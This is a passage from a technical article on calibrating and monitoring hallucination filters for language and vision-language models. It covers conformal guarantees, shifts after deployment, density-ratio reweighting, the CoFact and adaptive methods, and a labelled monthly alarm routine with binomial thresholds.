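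Strict limits still removed most of the text. On medical questions, with a 10% limit on responses containing any unsupported claim, filtering with a standard agreement score kept 24% of claims on average. Combining four scores, with the combination trained to keep as much as possible under the group-based rule, kept 39%. Cherian and colleagues also tried fixing the amount of text kept. The system aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims and gave the user a probability that the result was free of errors, such as 63% for a question about shingles vaccination. The stated probabilities mostly ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured rates. This guarantee resembles multicalibration, but it holds on average over calibration sets, whereas multicalibration applies to the calibration set in hand.

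Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), introduced in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026), uses the same kind of regression for sets of candidate answers. It samples several answers, scores each with a second model or a second pass through the same one, and uses the average score to measure difficulty. Hard questions get a looser threshold because their right answers tend to score lower. A claim filter would instead become stricter on difficult photographs.

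They tested CFC on school maths problems, trivia questions and photographs from the Flickr8k collection, for which Qwen2-VL-7B wrote and scored the captions. The table compares CFC with a single threshold and with keeping only the top candidate. "Worst fifth" is the result for the worst of five equal groups ordered by difficulty.

| Test and target | Rule | Sets with a right answer | Worst fifth | Average set size |
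|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 90% | Single threshold | 90.4% | 56.4% | 4.36 |
| Maths, 90% | CFC | 90.2% | 86.4% | 1.49 |
| Maths, 90% | Top answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| Captions, 97% | Single threshold | 95.6% | 85.2% | 1.84 |
| Captions, 97% | CFC | 95.8% | 93.2% | 0.99 |
| Captions, 97% | CFC, full set with safety margin | 97.3% | 95.2% | 1.42 |
| Captions, 97% | Top caption only | 96.4% | 93.2% | 1.00 |

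CFC did much better than a single threshold on the worst fifth. But just keeping the top candidate did at least as well as basic CFC in both tests, so these tasks were too easy to show much benefit from CFC. Only the version of CFC with a safety margin beat this baseline on captions, and it showed users more captions.

In these two tests, the theorem behind CFC applies to averages weighted by a quadratic function of difficulty, not to each fifth separately, so the worst fifth can still fall below the target. The proof also covers the full set, but basic CFC cuts the set short after its best-scoring accepted answer. On trivia questions with an 80% target, the shortened sets contained a right answer only 76.2% of the time.

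### Why no method can cover every photograph

If the groups kept shrinking, the guarantee would eventually have to hold for each photograph. Cherian and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no method can provide this without making strong assumptions about the data or producing useless outputs.

The reason is that a calibration set contains almost no information about any one photograph. Suppose a rule misses at most 5% of hallucinations on every photograph, whatever their source. Given any source and any photograph, a second source could differ from the first only in that one upload in a million is nearly identical to that photograph, and every claim the model makes about those uploads is false. A calibration set of 1,000 photographs from the second source has a 99.9% chance of containing none of them. The rule would then set the same thresholds as it did for the first source, so to keep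 its guarantee it would have to flag about 95% of claims about the chosen photograph.

The same argument applies to every other photograph, so the rule must flag about 95% of all claims, whether true or false. Accepting 5% of claims at random would work just as well. The argument fails only for inputs common enough to appear many times in the calibration set, such as a standard form that thousands of users upload. For all other inputs, a service can guarantee the error rate only over groups of inputs, not for each one.

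### What can change after launch

New kinds of image change the mix of claims. If counting claims grew from 20% to 60% of hallucinations in the earlier example, the missed-hallucination rate would rise from 5% to 12.5% (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 1.25%), even though the detector was no worse on either type. With a separate threshold for each type, the rate would stay at 5%, because a limit that holds for each type also holds for any mixture of them.

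A new model version changes both the errors and the scores. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to text from the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct responses could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. With some scores that measure whether a reference text supports the claim, the filter still met the target, but it removed many more correct claims.

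Even the same model can produce different scores if its operator changes the settings. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, which controls how much probability the model gives its top choice. They tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions and text classification, aiming to include the right answer 90% of the time.

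In one comparison, the live model ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Calibration under the same settings gave 90.2% coverage on a set of hard general questions, while calibration under other settings gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. Halving the temperature from 1 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so if two options have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the second drops to about 0.06. The options stay in the same order, but a threshold of 0.1 now excludes the less likely one from the prediction set. In other combinations of model and dataset, the effect was mild or the sets became larger than necessary, so operators can't predict the direction without testing.

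Changing the prompt can cause similar problems. If the service asks for longer descriptions, more claims will come late in the description, where hallucinations are more common. Changing the detector but keeping the old threshold τ is just as risky, as Xu and colleagues found when they added enlarged crops.

The guarantee does not cover hostile inputs, because a 5% missed-hallucination rate is an average over ordinary hallucinations. Someone who wants a forged invoice to pass can try 100 altered versions, find the few that score above τ and use only those. Exchangeability fails because the attacker chooses inputs by how the detector responds to them. More ordinary calibration data will not help, so the service needs other defences, such as limits on repeated uploads and human review of high-value documents.

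### Reweighting the calibration data

When only the mix of inputs has changed, a service can make its old calibration set resemble the new traffic. The density ratio w says how much more common an input has become:

w(x) = probability of x now / probability of x at calibration.

Nie and colleagues use this ratio to extend FactTest. Their method keeps each hallucinated calibration example with probability w/B, where B is the largest value w can take. The examples it keeps are distributed like new ones, so the binomial rule still applies.

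Suppose night photographs rise from 10% to 40% of uploads, and 20 of the service's 200 hallucinated calibration claims come from night photographs. The ratio is 4 for night photographs and 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, for the others. With B = 4, the service keeps all 20 night claims and about one in six of the other 180, for a total of about 50. It needs 59 for a 5% limit with 95% confidence, so the detector would have to flag everything. To keep 59 on average, the service would have to start with 236 hallucinated claims.

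The proof assumes that the service knows the ratio w exactly and that w has an upper limit. If a kind of image is absent from the calibration set, w is infinite for it and reweighting cannot account for it. The proof also assumes that the chance of an answer being correct, given the question and the answer, has not changed. In practice, a service would estimate w from a few features, such as image type and caption length, and a new model version could easily change how often long captions about street scenes are wrong. Nie and colleagues report that FactTest kept its advantage over other methods on text from outside the calibration source.

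### Adjusting the threshold continuously

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-estimates the density ratio with each new prompt and needs no new labels. It runs several estimators at once, each restarting at a different interval (1, 2, 4, 8 prompts and so on), and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. Short-lived estimators react to sudden changes, while long-lived ones are steadier.

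CoFact then calculates a weighted version of the ConfLVLM threshold. In the earlier example, with nine descriptions and α = 0.2, equal weights gave τ = 0.81. Suppose the new photograph is of a kind that has become three times as common relative to the rest, and the two descriptions with the highest values of S, 0.81 and 0.93, are of the same kind. The total weight is 7 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 3 = 16, where the final 3 belongs to the new description. Values up to 0.81 account for 10/16 of the weight, or 62.5%, and those up to 0.93 for 13/16, or 81%. The threshold rises to 0.93 because that is the first value at which the share reaches 80%.

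Hu and colleagues created four patterns of gradual and sudden change in two text datasets and aimed for 90% of responses to contain no false claims. The ranges below cover the four patterns, and "group-based" refers to the method of Cherian and colleagues.

| Dataset | Rule | Responses with no false claim | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Fixed threshold | 81–83% | 91% |
| Medical answers | Group-based | 94–95% | 36–40% |
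| Medical answers | CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% |
| Biographies | Fixed threshold | 88% | 78% |
| Biographies | Group-based | 72–73% | 91% |
| Biographies | CoFact | 90% | 75% |

The group-based result on biographies is surprising because a limit that holds in each group should still hold when the proportions of the groups change. Either the change involved more than the features the method used, or the method was not set up well for the comparison.

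The team also used 1,450 real chatbot prompts in the order users sent them, calibrating on the first half. The fixed threshold stayed below the target for most of the second half. CoFact also fell short for about the first 50 prompts but came close to the target after about 150. Its theorem limits only the average error over the whole period, and only approximately, so the error can be high for a week even if the average for the year is low. The theorem also assumes that the density ratio has a particular mathematical form and that the probability of a given response to a given prompt being correct stays the same.

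Adaptive conformal inference, an older method, uses new labels instead. It keeps a working target αₜ and updates it after each response:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errorₜ),

where errorₜ is 1 if the response contained an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, an error lowers the working target by 0.45 percentage points and a clean response raises it by 0.05. The two balance when one response in ten contains an error. The long-run average needs no assumption about how the inputs change, but the method needs a correct label for every response soon after it appears.

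The step size greatly affected the results in Hu and colleagues' comparison. On the medical answers, a step of 0.0005 gave 88% to 89% error-free responses and kept 72% to 75% of claims. The commonly recommended step of 0.005 gave 97% to 98% error-free responses but kept only 15% to 27% of the claims. CoFact needed no new labels and did about as well as the best step size.

### Recalibrating from scratch

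A service that collects new labels and sets τ again does not have to estimate any ratio. It only has to assume that conditions stay the same until the next recalibration. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's matched results, calibrating under the live settings restored coverage to the target, which supports this approach. Recalibrating this way is also the safest choice after a new model version, because both the scores and the errors may have changed.

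If the operator switches between known settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under each one and always using the most cautious of the resulting thresholds. For a claim filter that limits missed hallucinations, the most cautious threshold is the highest τ. Using the highest τ would not safely limit the accepted-error rate, because that rate can rise with τ.

There is little evidence from images. Nie et al., Hu et al., Cherian et al., and Doula and Mühlhäuser tested their methods only on text, and CFC's only image test was on captions. The proofs do not depend on the type of input, but estimating a density ratio for photographs may be harder than for medical questions or page views.

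### A monitoring routine

Suppose the service describes 20,000 photographs a month and draws one claim from each description. Its detector normally accepts 49% of the claims, and about 2% of those accepted are hallucinated. Each month, people label a random sample of 200 accepted claims and 100 flagged ones, without knowing which ones the detector accepted. User complaints can't replace this labeling, because blind users often can't tell that a description is wrong.

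The accepted sample gives the accepted-error rate directly. The flagged sample is necessary for the other rates. If A is the share of claims accepted, e the share of accepted claims that are hallucinated and h the share of flagged claims that are hallucinated, then

missed-hallucination rate = Ae / (Ae + (1 − A)h).

With A = 0.49, e = 0.02 and h = 0.37, this is 4.9%. The estimate is rough because it rests on about four accepted errors a month. The service should combine several months of data before judging it.

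Suppose the service has promised an accepted-error rate of at most 5%. The alarm should go off at a number of errors among the 200 accepted claims that would be very unlikely if the true rate were still within that limit. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the binomial distribution gives the following chances.

| Errors among 200 accepted claims | Chance in one month |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 55% |
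| 16 or more | 4.4% |
| 18 or more | 1.2% |
| 20 or more | 0.27% |

An alarm set at 16 has up to a 4.4% chance of going off falsely in one month, but up to a 1 − 0.956¹², or 42%, chance over 12 months. Limiting the monthly chance to 5%/12, or 0.42%, keeps the yearly chance below 5%. The service therefore sets the alarm at 20, which gives a yearly chance of at most 3.2%.

This alarm is slow to detect moderate problems. If the true rate jumped to 10%, the alarm would have a 53% chance of going off in the first month and a 90% chance of going off within three months. At 15%, it would almost certainly go off in the first month. The service can add an early warning at 10 errors, which prompts an investigation but no change to τ. Fewer than 1% of months would reach this threshold at the normal rate of 2%, compared with 55% at a rate of 5%.

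Some checks need no labels. The detector normally flags 51% of claims. With 20,000 photographs, chance moves that share by only about 0.35 percentage points, so a month at 54% means the inputs or the pipeline have changed. The service can also score a fixed set of photographs and claims every day. If those scores move, the detector has changed, even if the supplier has announced nothing. Neither check can show whether errors have become more common.

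The service should recalibrate after any change to the model, the prompts, the claim splitter, the detector, the image processing or the temperature, without waiting for an alarm. Until the new threshold is ready, it can keep the old version running or send claims to reviewers. The new calibration set can include monthly labels from after the change. Because the service samples accepted claims at about twice the rate of flagged ones, it should first discard half of the labeled accepted claims at random.
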